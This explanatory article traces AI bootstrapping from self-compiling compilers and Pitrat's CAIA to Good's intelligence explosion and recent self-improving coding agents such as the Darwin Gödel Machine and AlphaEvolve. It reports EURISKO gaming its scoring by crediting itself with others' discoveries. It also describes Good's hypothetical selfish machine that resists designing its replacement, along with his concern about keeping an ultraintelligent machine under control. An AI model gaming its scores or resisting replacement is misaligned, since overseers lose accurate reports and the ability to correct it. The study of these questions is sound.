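# Bootstrapping AI: how each system helps build its successor, and what the human leader decides

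## What it means for an AI system to help build its successor

Bootstrapping an AI system means building it through a series of versions, each of which does part of the work of making the next. The French AI researcher Jacques Pitrat developed the idea over several decades. He took it from compiler writing, where programmers had used it since the late 1950s, and AI companies now practise a form of it with large models. The name goes back to Baron Munchausen, the hero of tall tales who lifted himself by his own bootstraps. The method sounds impossible because it seems to require using a system to build itself before it exists.

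*Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l'IA* (Porcheron, 2022) quotes Pitrat's 1995 definition of bootstrapping as a succession of objects over time, each more refined than the last, in which each object helps make its successor and none makes itself. Pitrat thought the method useful whenever people think a job would be easier if they had already done it.

A *version*, then, is one complete working system in the chain, and its *successor* is the version that it is helping to build.

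### How a compiler comes to translate itself

A processor runs only machine instructions, which are small operations such as "add these two numbers" or "jump to line 40 if the result is zero". People prefer to write in programming languages, so they use a program called a compiler to translate their code into machine instructions. Language designers often want to write the compiler in the same language it translates, but then they have nothing to translate the compiler with.

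Porcheron describes how to build a compiler written in the language it compiles. The programmer first writes a compiler for a small part of the language by hand, in machine instructions. Using only that part, the programmer writes a compiler for a somewhat larger part and compiles it with the first compiler, which produces a working compiler for the larger part. The programmer repeats this until the compiler covers the whole language.

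Porcheron's example starts with counted loops ("do this 10 times") and leaves while loops ("do this as long as x is above zero") for later. A toy language can extend this example over three versions.

Version 1 accepts only assignments, simple tests and counted loops. The programmer keeps it small because writing it in machine instructions is slow and miserable work.

Version 2 must also accept while loops, but its own text cannot contain any because version 1 would reject them. This makes version 2 harder to write. To read a name such as "total" in a program, a compiler must take in letters until the letters stop, and nobody knows beforehand how many there will be. With only counted loops available, the programmer writes a loop of 100 turns that does nothing once the name has ended, and accepts that longer names will fail. The text of version 2 contains the word "while" only as five letters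 to look for in other programs. When version 2 finds them, it outputs a test, a jump past the loop if the test fails, the translated body of the loop, and a jump back to the test. The programmer can write all of this without a while loop, then run version 1 on the text to produce a working version 2.

Version 3 adds procedures, which are named pieces of a program that other pieces can call. The programmer can now write the name reader so that it keeps reading while the next character is a letter. This removes the padded loop and the limit of 100. Version 2 translates the text of version 3.

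| Version | What it accepts | Language of its own text | What made it runnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assignments, tests, counted loops | Machine instructions | The programmer, by hand |
| 2 | The same, plus while loops | The language of version 1 | Version 1 |
| 3 | The same, plus procedures | The language of version 2 | Version 2 |

If the programmer now rewrites version 3 using procedures and has version 3 translate the result, the compiler for the whole language will be written in that language, and version 1 will no longer be needed.

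Some language designers bootstrap in one large step instead. *Ascending the Ladder to Self-Sustainability* (Jakubovic and Petricek, 2022) describes a method in which the designer writes the complete compiler in the new language, translates it by hand into an existing language such as C++, uses the C++ program to compile the original text, and then discards the C++. Tim Hart and Mike Levin took another route at MIT in 1962. They ran their new compiler for the language LISP on an existing LISP interpreter, a program that carries out other programs directly without translating them first, until the compiler could compile its own text. Every route has to start with something from outside the chain.

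The older version contributes little. Versions 1 and 2 save the programmer a lot of tedious work by doing the translating, but every idea in version 3 came from the programmer. Pitrat wanted an AI system to contribute much more.

### From compilers to AI

Pitrat favored bootstrapping because he doubted that people could give programs the knowledge they need. In a 1979 reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quoted by Porcheron, he argued that human experts cannot list what they know, because much of it is unconscious and surfaces only when a problem calls it up. Programmers therefore could not extract intelligence from experts and type it in. Programs would have to discover knowledge themselves, which would require *metaknowledge*, Pitrat's word for knowledge about knowledge, including how to discover it. Dormoy (2020), in *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, argues for bootstrapping more bluntly,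 saying that humans are too limited to build a general AI alone.

In his lectures, Pitrat illustrated such metaknowledge with a rule from the programs of the American researcher Douglas Lenat. The rule says that if a concept involves a set, a program should study the cases where the set is very small or very large. When the rule is applied to the set of divisors of a whole number, numbers with very many divisors lead to little, but those with very few turn out to be the primes. Since such a rule is itself a piece of knowledge, a program might use it to look for better rules of the same kind, and could then follow the compiler writers' method.

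Porcheron tried a modest form of this in his doctoral thesis, which he finished under Pitrat in 1990. He worked on a language of if-then rules, the kind used in expert systems of the period, and wrote roughly 500 metarules for turning a set of such rules into an efficient program. Around 100 of them produced a simpler starting language, and the other 400 analysed and compiled the final one. The starting engine ran rules in the order a person had listed them, while in the final engine the metarules determined a good order.

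The rules of an industrial expert system ran much faster when compiled than on an ordinary engine. Porcheron showed the result to Pitrat, who said it was very good and that he must now apply the metarules to themselves. Porcheron did this with about forty metarules. Once compiled by their own method, they ran clearly faster than on an ordinary engine, and slightly faster than the version whose order a person had fixed ran on the starting engine.

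This is a small result. It covers forty rules and one round, Porcheron gives no timings, and the metarules became faster with no sign that the choices they produced were any better. Still, the system took over ordering the rules, which a person used to do, and did it a little better. Giving the current version a kind of work that people previously did is called a *handover*, and a chain of AI systems consists largely of handovers.

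Much of the compiler procedure also applies to AI. Somebody still has to build a first version without help from an earlier one, though it may be crude and is no longer needed once better versions are running. The specification is harder to carry over. A programming language's definition determines what every program in it should do, so people who disagree about whether version 3 of a compiler is correct can check it with test programs. They can also have the finished compiler translate its own text, have the resulting program translate the same text again, and compare the two outputs, since any difference indicates a bug.

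No such document exists for "more intelligent". If a successor proves more theorems than the current version but takes ten times as long and writes worse code, whether it is an improvement depends on what it is for. Measuring it with a benchmark still relies on human judgment, because somebody has to choose the benchmark. Even for Porcheron's forty rules, a person picked the goal of speed, which is among the easiest goals to measure. A chain of ever more intelligent systems also has no natural end, unlike the compiler chain, which ends when the compiler covers the whole language.

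In a chain of AI systems, a *step* is the moment when a successor replaces the current version as the system that does the building. The chain needs a *leader*, the person or body that sets the goal of each step and decides when to take it. Finishing a successor does not count as a step, because the leader can still decline to use it. The leader relies on a *checker*, such as a test, a proof, another model or a person, to determine whether an answer, a piece of code or a successor is good.

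The *human share* is the part of the work on a successor that people still do, and its size depends on what is counted. For version 3 of the toy compiler, the human share is 100 percent of the lines of text, since the programmer typed them all, but close to zero percent of the machine instructions, because version 2 produced those.

### Self-editing programs, shared work and recursive self-improvement

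People use "self-improving" for at least three different arrangements, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

A program that edits itself need not be intelligent. Jakubovic and Petricek call a programming system self-sustainable if users can change it from within. One of their two best-known examples is Smalltalk, a programming environment that contains its own machinery as ordinary objects. If users add a way to enter formulas in standard mathematical notation, they can immediately use that notation to rewrite the system's own code, including the code for the notation. A person still thinks of every change made inside the system.

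Bootstrapping in Pitrat's sense is a series of steps in which people and the AI system share the work. His stated aim was for AI to build most of its own final state, and his last system, CAIA, was an attempt to create an artificial AI researcher. The system can take on much more of the work while a person still chooses the goals.

Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had described a version of this thirty years earlier, in which the aim was to improve a team of people together with their tools. His report was about making people more effective at hard intellectual problems, and he recommended starting with computer programmers. A programmer's working material has an unambiguous form that a computer can process, and few other complex products can be tested as bluntly as by asking "Does it actually work?" His main reason, though, was that the researchers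 were programmers themselves, so whatever they made for programmers would speed up their own research.

Engelbart proposed letting a group of four to six people build tools for their own programming. They were to get good at the kind of programming "that you find you have to do in your research". They should get quick, rough improvements working first, then use them on the harder problems. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time for more scientific method. Later, a separate group would make tools for the researchers full time, and he described that group as lifting itself by the bootstraps.

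Engelbart's laboratory later demonstrated hyperlinked, networked computing in 1968, which the Doug Engelbart Institute credits to this approach. The Institute may well be right, but no second team worked on the same problems without the feedback, so how much the feedback added is unknown. Engelbart never intended the human share of the work to shrink, because he wanted to improve the people themselves.

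Recursive self-improvement, in the strong sense, is a chain in which AI systems design and build better successors without human direction. The classic statement of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) already contained the core idea that a good enough machine can start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" follows.

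*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous form of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided, Good added, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

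That condition requires more than obedience. As Good words it, the people in charge do not know how to control the machine and must learn how from the machine itself, so they must either trust its explanation or find an independent way to check it.

Unlike Pitrat, Good starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, while a bootstrapped chain can begin with a system that helps with one tedious part of building its successor. Good's conclusion is also weaker than it seems, because his definition allows that a machine that can design a better one may find the next improvement harder than the last. In 1962, he guessed that the machine he described would arrive in 1978. By the 2000s, so many learning programs had improved for a while and then stalled that AI researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could go on improving itself without limit.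 This was a fair description of the programs they had seen, but it didn't prove that every program would stall.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it is built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This removes the machine's motive to refuse, but it has a drawback he did not mention. Unless somebody builds in a point for review, the leader no longer has a definite moment to compare the new version with the current one and reject it, as they would with a separate successor.

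Pitrat believed that a bootstrapped chain of systems could eventually take AI past human intelligence. According to Porcheron, Pitrat kept stressing to his students how extremely hard it is to find the smallest set of metaknowledge that would start the chain.

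## Building the first version by hand

Whoever starts a chain has to decide how much to build by hand before the system starts helping. A first version with too little knowledge can't do useful work on its successor, but one that is too ambitious takes years of the labour that bootstrapping should save.

Pitrat tried to settle this question by searching for the smallest starting set. He did not expect to live to see the work finished, according to *Seminar with Jacques Pitrat, the father of symbolic AI*, an account by the software company Yseop of a talk he gave in Paris.

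He kept the early versions small by giving them easier work. His 2009 book *Artificial Beings* explains how he did this with CAIA, his artificial AI researcher. At first he gave CAIA only constraint problems, which require finding values that satisfy a list of conditions. Examples include Sudoku and planning a dinner around the guests' tastes, the contents of the fridge and the budget. He also gave CAIA each problem in a formal language close to mathematical notation, so that it wouldn't have to handle the ambiguities of French or English until a later step.

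Pitrat complained that AI researchers are too intelligent and not lazy enough, so they do work that their systems ought to do, according to Sabah (2022) in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*. If a programmer works out a clever method and hard-codes it, the system can run the method but has no way to improve it.

### Rules and metarules

Pitrat's remedy was to write knowledge separately from the instructions for using it, in a form computer scientists call *declarative*. *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat* (Starynkevitch and Chakravarti, 2021) quotes an example he gave in 1982. In an ordinary program, A = B + C is an instruction to add two numbers. If the programmer states it as a fact instead, a system can use it to calculate A, to find B or C by subtraction, or to detect a contradiction when it has all three values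 and they don't satisfy the equation. The person writes one line, and the system has to work out which use suits the situation.

If-then rules are a convenient way to write it. Porcheron gives an example about friendship: if Y is a friend of X, Z is a friend of Y, and Z is over 20, then add Z to X's friends. A metarule has the same form but is about other rules. In words, one of Porcheron's metarules is roughly that if rule 1 adds a kind of fact that appears in the conditions of rule 2, then rule 1 influences rule 2.

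Suppose a system applies this metarule with the friendship rule in both places. The friendship rule adds friendships, and friendships are among its conditions, so the rule influences itself. Each friendship it adds may trigger it again, and an engine that applies it naively could get stuck in a loop. The metarule detects that risk without referring to friends, so it would work just as well on rules about train timetables. It also works on metarules, since they are rules too.

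This metarule helps a system use knowledge it already has. Porcheron thinks metarules that discover new knowledge, like Lenat's advice to study very small and very large sets, are far harder to write. Pitrat's minimal starting set would have to include some of these harder metarules.

### Porcheron's 500 metarules

Porcheron tested the easier kind in his thesis with a system called MILORE, which used 400 of its 500 metarules for compiling. MILORE first drew a graph of which rules could influence which others, then split the graph into connected groups and ordered them. Last, it determined how to run the rules efficiently, for instance how many intermediate results to keep in memory, and whether part of the rule base was really a fixed procedure that it could turn straight into code.

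His first test used other people's rules. One set of about fifteen rules diagnosed faults in a computer system. In slides from 2020, Porcheron describes charts that compare the running time and memory use of MILORE and an ordinary inference engine, a program that applies rules to facts, as the number of machines to diagnose grows. The compiled rules ran much faster.

The second test was the one Pitrat asked for, in which about forty of the metarules compiled themselves. These forty had the job of compiling the condition parts of rules, and Porcheron timed them on larger and larger numbers of conditions in three set-ups:

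| Engine | Form of the forty metarules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference engine | Not compiled by MILORE | Clearly the slowest |
| Starting engine | Starting language, in an order fixed by a person | Much faster |
| Final engine | Final language, unordered, compiled by themselves | Slightly faster still |

The small difference between the last two rows matters more than the large one above it, because the final engine ran no slower without the order Porcheron had given to the rules and to the conditions inside each rule. He could therefore discard the starting language.

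Porcheron wrote hundreds of metarules so that MILORE could take over one job, putting rules in order. MILORE did not write any of them itself. For a leader deciding how much to supply, that much work is worthwhile only if the same metarules serve many other rule bases, or if later versions start to write their own.

### MACISTE, MALICE and CAIA

Pitrat spent more than thirty years on his own chain of systems, which started in 1982 with MACISTE. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti think the first version of MACISTE was an inference engine that specialised in mathematical proofs, with a few thousand lines written by hand in the programming language C.

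Pitrat then began replacing the engine's instructions with rules that did the same job. Quinqueton (2022), in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, recalls a 1986 lecture in which Pitrat explained this method. Pitrat suggested measuring progress by a half-life, as physicists do for radioactive isotopes. An engine of 4,000 instructions with a half-life of two years would have 1,000 left after four years.

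MACISTE gradually turned into CAIA (*Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle*). Pitrat writes in *Artificial Beings* that CAIA began in 1985 and went through about 1,500 versions, each of which helped to generate the next. He averaged more than one version a week, so most of the steps must have been small. He worked on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. He retired in 2000 but continued his research until the last months of his life, according to *L'œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)* (Prade and Haton, 2022).

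*A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (Pitrat, 2008) describes CAIA as five agents (programs with separate jobs) and names three as the most important. MALICE solves constraint problems and looks for elegant solutions. MONITOR watches over MALICE. MANAGER chooses what to do next. It can write a program for one specific problem, generate knowledge for MALICE to use, run experiments, make up new problems, look for anomalies in the results, gather information about a bug, or work out why MALICE failed to find an elegant solution.

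MALICE developed from ALICE, a general constraint solver by Pitrat's student Jean-Louis Laurière. Quinqueton describes three ways of running MALICE. In the "intelligent" mode, it reasons to an answer and tries very few possibilities. In the combinatorial mode, it writes, compiles and runs a program that searches through the possibilities. In the third, it reasons until it can make no more progress, then writes a search program for the rest of the problem.

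One of Quinqueton's examples shows the system at work. The problem is to find positive whole numbers A, B and C and a prime number P such that

A × B = 311,850 × P and A² + B² = C².

CAIA first looks for symmetries and finds that swapping A and B changes nothing. It adds the condition that B is no larger than A, to avoid finding every solution twice. Next it splits the problem into three cases, according to which of the numbers are even. In each case it shows that A × B is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is not a multiple of 4, P must be even, so it must be 2, the only even prime. A × B is therefore 623,700. Across the three cases there are 90 ways to write that number as a product, and CAIA checks each one to see whether A² + B² is a perfect square. It finds two solutions: A = 825, B = 756 and C = 1,119; and A = 1,155, B = 540 and C = 1,275.

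The search for symmetries is the part that matters for bootstrapping. To find which swaps leave a problem's conditions unchanged, CAIA sets up another constraint problem and solves it by the same method as the others. An improvement to the solver can therefore also improve how CAIA prepares problems for it.

### What Pitrat still did himself

Pitrat called a long unattended run of CAIA a "life". Several lasted more than three million seconds, or over a month of running day and night, and he writes that he did not intervene or even watch. CAIA created methods, tried them, invented problems and decided which problems were interesting enough to keep. When it hit a bug, it located the faulty instructions and broke out of any loop the bug had caused.

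CAIA analysed its experiments and found the wrong instructions, but he interpreted the analyses and made the corrections. He could have let a life run longer, but after a month he had "more than enough improvements to make", and it was better to build them in and start a new life from a higher level.

In Pitrat's account, the person who decides when to take a step also studies the results and makes the changes that define the new version. "I call this person the leader of the bootstrap", he wrote. He was the leader of CAIA's bootstrap, so he did much more than approve successors. He hoped that AI systems would eventually build better ones without human help, but said that CAIA was very far from doing so.

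CAIA's progress is difficult to judge from outside. According to Yseop, it solved 230 families of problems and usually did better than algorithms made for them. That would be impressive, but Yseop's account includes no comparisons. Prade and Haton warn against reading too much into the name. They see CAIA as more like a super-ALICE than a human brain, which seems fair, since nearly everything on record about it concerns constraint problems and arithmetic.

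### Half a million lines of C

In February 2016 Pitrat gave CAIA's code to the programmer Basile Starynkevitch. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti count 3,834 C files totaling 514,950 lines, all of which CAIA had generated. It could generate them again in about half an hour when a person typed the command WU. CAIA translated all its sets of rules into C, used a standard compiler to turn the C into machine instructions, and linked the pieces into a new working system.

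Yet according to Yseop's account of the seminar, CAIA had programmed only about 15 percent of its own modules. Neither source mentions the other's figure, but the two figures probably count different things. Pitrat called a set of rules an "expertise", and CAIA produced its C by translating expertises. All the C was machine-written in the same sense as a compiler's output, even where a person had thought of every rule behind it. The 15 percent most likely refers to modules whose content CAIA had worked out, since the same account describes Pitrat using new metarules to rewrite existing modules. For someone running a chain, the smaller number is a much better guide to what the system contributed, because a program could produce half a million lines of C by translating rules without having worked out any of them.

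CAIA also depended on software that neither it nor Pitrat had written. *From CAIA to RefPerSys* (Starynkevitch, 2020) quotes Pitrat's admission that there were two such programs, the compiler GCC and the operating system Linux. Pitrat played down GCC's role, arguing that CAIA used only a small part of the C language. But Starynkevitch found that compiling CAIA used about 80 percent of GCC's optimisation passes, the stages that make a program faster. GCC alone has more than five million lines of code, ten times as many as CAIA. So people supplied more than the few thousand lines that Pitrat may have begun with.

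The chain also depended on Pitrat himself. The generated C has very short names and no explanatory comments, and he documented the format of the data files only in handwritten notebooks. Starynkevitch tried for several hours to change one rule so that CAIA would produce the right type of file on Linux, and failed. The copy he received contains a warning not to use the command that starts a new life, because Pitrat had left many modifications unfinished. Although Pitrat had built a system that could regenerate all its own code, when he died in 2019 he left nobody who could easily take over as its leader.

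### The staircase plan

RefPerSys, short for Reflexive Persistent System, is an attempt by Starynkevitch and a few volunteers to build a successor that other people can use. Starynkevitch draws the plan as a staircase. The programmers add one small feature to the current version, use the improved version to generate the next one, then repeat the process. Each feature should make the next one easier to write. The project's long-term aim is to generate most of its C++ code, and ideally all of it, according to FOSDEM's *Welcome to the RefPerSys stand!* (2022), a page from an open-source software conference.

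The plan corrects several of Pitrat's habits. RefPerSys freely uses existing software libraries, which he avoided because he disliked black boxes and had found it painful to move his system from one computer to another. It stores its data as text. It also keeps old versions because, in any chain of systems that build their successors, a bug in the code that generates code can leave a system unable to regenerate itself. The programmers must then go back to a version that still works.

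By mid-2021, RefPerSys had more than 22,000 lines of handwritten C++, but no funding and no applications. Its developers worked on it in their spare time. They described the handwritten code as fragile and repetitive and said a generator should produce much of it, but they still had to write the generator. Their first version was already several times larger than the one they attribute to Pitrat, and it was not yet much help in building the rest. They estimated that the remaining work would take several years full time.

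### EURISKO and the opposite bet

Douglas Lenat had meanwhile tried to get a program to discover the harder kind of metaknowledge. His earlier program AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore mathematics, but it could not change them. EURISKO, which he described in a 1983 article, stored its heuristics in a form it could modify, so it could use them to look for better ones. Pitrat considered it one of the most impressive systems of its kind, but regretted that he could not examine its programs in detail.

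EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of the game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a fixed budget. Its fleet won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat regularly went through its results, threw out the bad ideas and steered it towards the promising ones, whereas Pitrat left CAIA alone for a month. Lenat's impression was that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, though he added that neither could have won alone. His pruning clearly mattered, and it makes EURISKO's own ability hard to judge, because even a program that produces ten bad ideas for each good one looks brilliant after someone has removed the bad ones.

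One of the bad ideas was a new heuristic that climbed almost to the highest possible score, and Lenat could not at first see why. EURISKO scored heuristics by the discoveries they had contributed to, and this one was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever some other part of the program found something valuable.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown looked back at AM and partly explained the stall. AM wrote mathematical concepts as short LISP programs, and a small change to a short LISP program often produces another meaningful concept. Heuristics are longer and more delicate, so most small changes ruin them. EURISKO had a special language to make such changes safer, but a person had to design a language that suited the subject. Lenat came to think that the program had too little knowledge of the world to keep finding good ideas. He turned to CYC, a huge store of common-sense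 knowledge that people would enter largely by hand, in the hope that a system that already had a lot of knowledge would learn more easily.

Pitrat kept looking for the smallest possible start, while Lenat decided that the start had to be enormous. Neither reached the point where the system could carry on without its leader, so how much the leader must supply remains an open question for rule-based systems.

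### What language models start from

Porcheron points to a later system that seems to favour starting small. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became the world's best Go player by playing against itself, starting with no knowledge of Go except the rules. But the rules were only a small part of what people had put into the system. They had also written the learning method and the search program around it. And the rules of Go determine exactly who won each game, a perfect check that few subjects have.

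Large language models start from an enormous amount of human knowledge, as Lenat recommended, but nobody types it in as rules, which is in line with Pitrat's view of method. Developers collect text that people wrote for other purposes, including a great deal of computer code, and train a network to predict how it continues. This avoids the problem Pitrat raised in 1979, that experts can't list what they know, because much of that knowledge shows in what they write and the network can learn it from there. However, developers can't directly read what the network has learned, whereas Pitrat could read any of CAIA's rules.

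The training code is the nearest thing to Pitrat's handwritten engine. People wrote its early versions without help from a language model, and it is tiny compared with the training text. A network that continues text becomes the first version in a bootstrapped chain only when its developers can give it some of the work on its successor, such as writing part of the next training program. A company that starts today can skip much of the handwork by using somebody else's model from the first day, as Pitrat used GCC.

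The third item is computing power, which changes the leader's position more than the other two. CAIA could regenerate its code in half an hour on a desktop computer, so Pitrat could produce some 1,500 versions and didn't need to worry much about a bad one. Training a large language model from scratch takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, so the leader gets far fewer attempts and has to pay for each one before knowing whether the successor is any good.

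## Having the current version write the successor's code

A company that can afford only a few large training runs can still afford thousands of attempts at the code behind them. To compare two versions of a data loader, a programmer runs both on the same files, checks that the outputs match and sees which is faster. This takes minutes and doesn't require an agreed definition of intelligence. Code is usually the first work that people hand over to AI, mainly because it is so easy to test. Engelbart made a similar point in 1962 when he recommended starting with programmers.

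The current version is much better suited to writing code whose quality can be measured than code whose quality depends on human judgment. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), the published successes all had a number to optimise, such as the length of a warehouse route or the area of a chip layout. A leader can therefore hand over the job of speeding up the slowest routine in a training program long before handing over the design of the whole program.

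### Propose, test, keep

AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, follows the loop that most of these projects use. It combines Gemini language models with an automatic scoring program called an evaluator. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, describe what people have to supply, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the rest:

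1. People choose the goal. They supply a working program, mark the parts that the system may change, and write the evaluator.
2. The system takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt for the language models.
3. The models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator compiles and runs each changed program, and scores the result.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the system returns to the second step.

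The database also keeps some variety, for instance programs of different lengths, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

People do only the first step, but in it they have to specify nearly everything they want. The online retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its demand forecasts. Its evaluator combined accuracy over the first seven days with accuracy over the full 28, and added a heavy penalty for forecasts that were too low, because the company wanted to avoid running out of stock. Without the penalty, low forecasts would have scored no worse than equally inaccurate high ones. A gap in the evaluator can also let useless code rank highly, as happened with EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic.

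### Proof before a change, or a test after it

The loop needs a rule for accepting changes. The strictest one comes from the *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine makes a change only after its proof searcher has proved that the change increases expected utility, which is the average score it can expect on the measure of success its designers gave it.

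Such a machine would make only changes it had proved beneficial, but those proofs are hard to find. One can imagine a proof for a simple change, such as a coding system replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same output. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up on proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their example is a coding system that gives its language model a new tool for running tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse a model that works better without it, and the only way to find out is to try it.

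Their Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, a small Python program that lets a language model work on a codebase. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

On each turn, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few children, but any agent can be picked. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent then tries 10 coding tasks. If it does well, it gets a larger set. Testing is expensive, so the system saves the longest tests for the strongest candidates. A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent.

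That last rule is unusual, and it helped produce the best agent. Two of that agent's ancestors, from turns 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 turns on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real codebase and a problem to fix, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Models have since saturated SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), so 50% is no longer remarkable. The rise is still informative because the first and last agents ran on the same language model during the tests, so all of the gain came from the program around it. The later agents could view a file by line numbers, replace a chosen piece of text instead of the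 whole file, and make several attempts at a task before a model picked the best.

Two comparison runs each removed one part of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes instead of its improved successors, and scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. The full system beat both. This is fairly good evidence that letting improved agents do the editing helped, which is the central claim of bootstrapping. Porcheron could test that claim only on forty rules.

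People still controlled the most important parts of the system. The agents could not change the tests, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or, most importantly, the language model that supplies most of their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems might rewrite their own training scripts to produce a new model, but they left this out because training takes so much computing power. A successor in their experiment is therefore a better set of tools and habits for an existing model. These improvements carried over to another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% when placed in the first agent from the SWE-bench run and 59.5% when placed in the last.

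### Letting the system rewrite the improver

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several follow-ups. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's promise from all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. The most ambitious follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), starts from a weakness in the original design.

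The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its agents practise coding, which is also the skill they need to change themselves. Practice at the task therefore makes them better at improving themselves. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own program. The original system also used a fixed procedure, which people had written for coding, to turn test results into instructions about what to improve.

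A hyperagent puts two programs into one. The *task agent* does the job and the *meta agent* makes the changes, and the meta agent can rewrite itself as well as the task agent. The team tried this on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. They ran each method five times for 100 turns. These are the median scores on tasks that the systems had not practised on:

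| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the progress. The starting agent failed because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the climb to 0.710 came from learning that format. The lead over the hand-adapted version is also too small to be statistically significant. But even matching that version means the system has taken over adaptation work that people previously had to do. On Polyglot, the full system improved about as much as the original had.

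Better evidence that the improver itself improved comes from a transfer test. The team took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot reward tasks, froze their meta agents, and had them build graders for mathematics olympiad solutions. The starting meta agent had a median gain of zero over 50 attempts. The experienced ones produced much better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than its accompanying task agent. Some had written themselves a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed, which are useful in any subject.

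Again, the system could not change the language models, the tests or, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen. *Hyperagents* explicitly does not claim that the system's improvement is unlimited or speeds itself up.

### Savings that go back into the pipeline

AlphaEvolve works on code that Google uses to build and run its models, so it can help with a real successor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports the first round of results. The system found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication, the basic operation in training a neural network. This made one kernel, a small routine that runs on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for the attention step in language models by up to 32.5%. Its new scheduling rule for Google's data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also removed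 unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming version of the TPU, Google's AI chip. Chip designers checked that change for correctness before accepting it, according to VentureBeat.

If making a kernel 23% faster cut total training time by 1%, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. To save more, the system has to work on another part of the program, where somebody must again define the task and write an evaluator.

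Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Google's engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to optimise the design of the next TPUs, and had built a circuit it had designed directly into the silicon. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The system also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. In July 2026, Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers.

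The 1% saving counts as bootstrapping, despite its small size, because it helps build later Gemini models. Gemini models proposed the faster kernel, Google trains Gemini models with it, and later Gemini models can run AlphaEvolve. The logistics company FM Logistic got a much larger improvement, 10.4% better warehouse routes, but those routes don't help build the next Gemini. The kernel also goes beyond what the toy compiler did for its successor, because here the system itself found the new way to split the multiplication.

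Small savings can add up, too. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows roughly threefold a year, so a given result needs about a third of the computing power it needed a year before. They attribute most of this growth to many incremental changes. It would take about 110 successive reductions of 1% to reach a factor of three, so each one contributes modestly to a year's progress, but it also frees some computing power for finding the next one.

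### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic gives every Claude model it releases a small version of this job. Claude gets the training code for a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster code must still pass the original correctness tests. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

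A training run that originally took 52 minutes would take about 17 minutes after Opus 4's changes, 13 after the person's and 1 after Mythos Preview's. Data Science Dojo reports a 69.61x speedup for the later Mythos 5, on what appears to be the same test.

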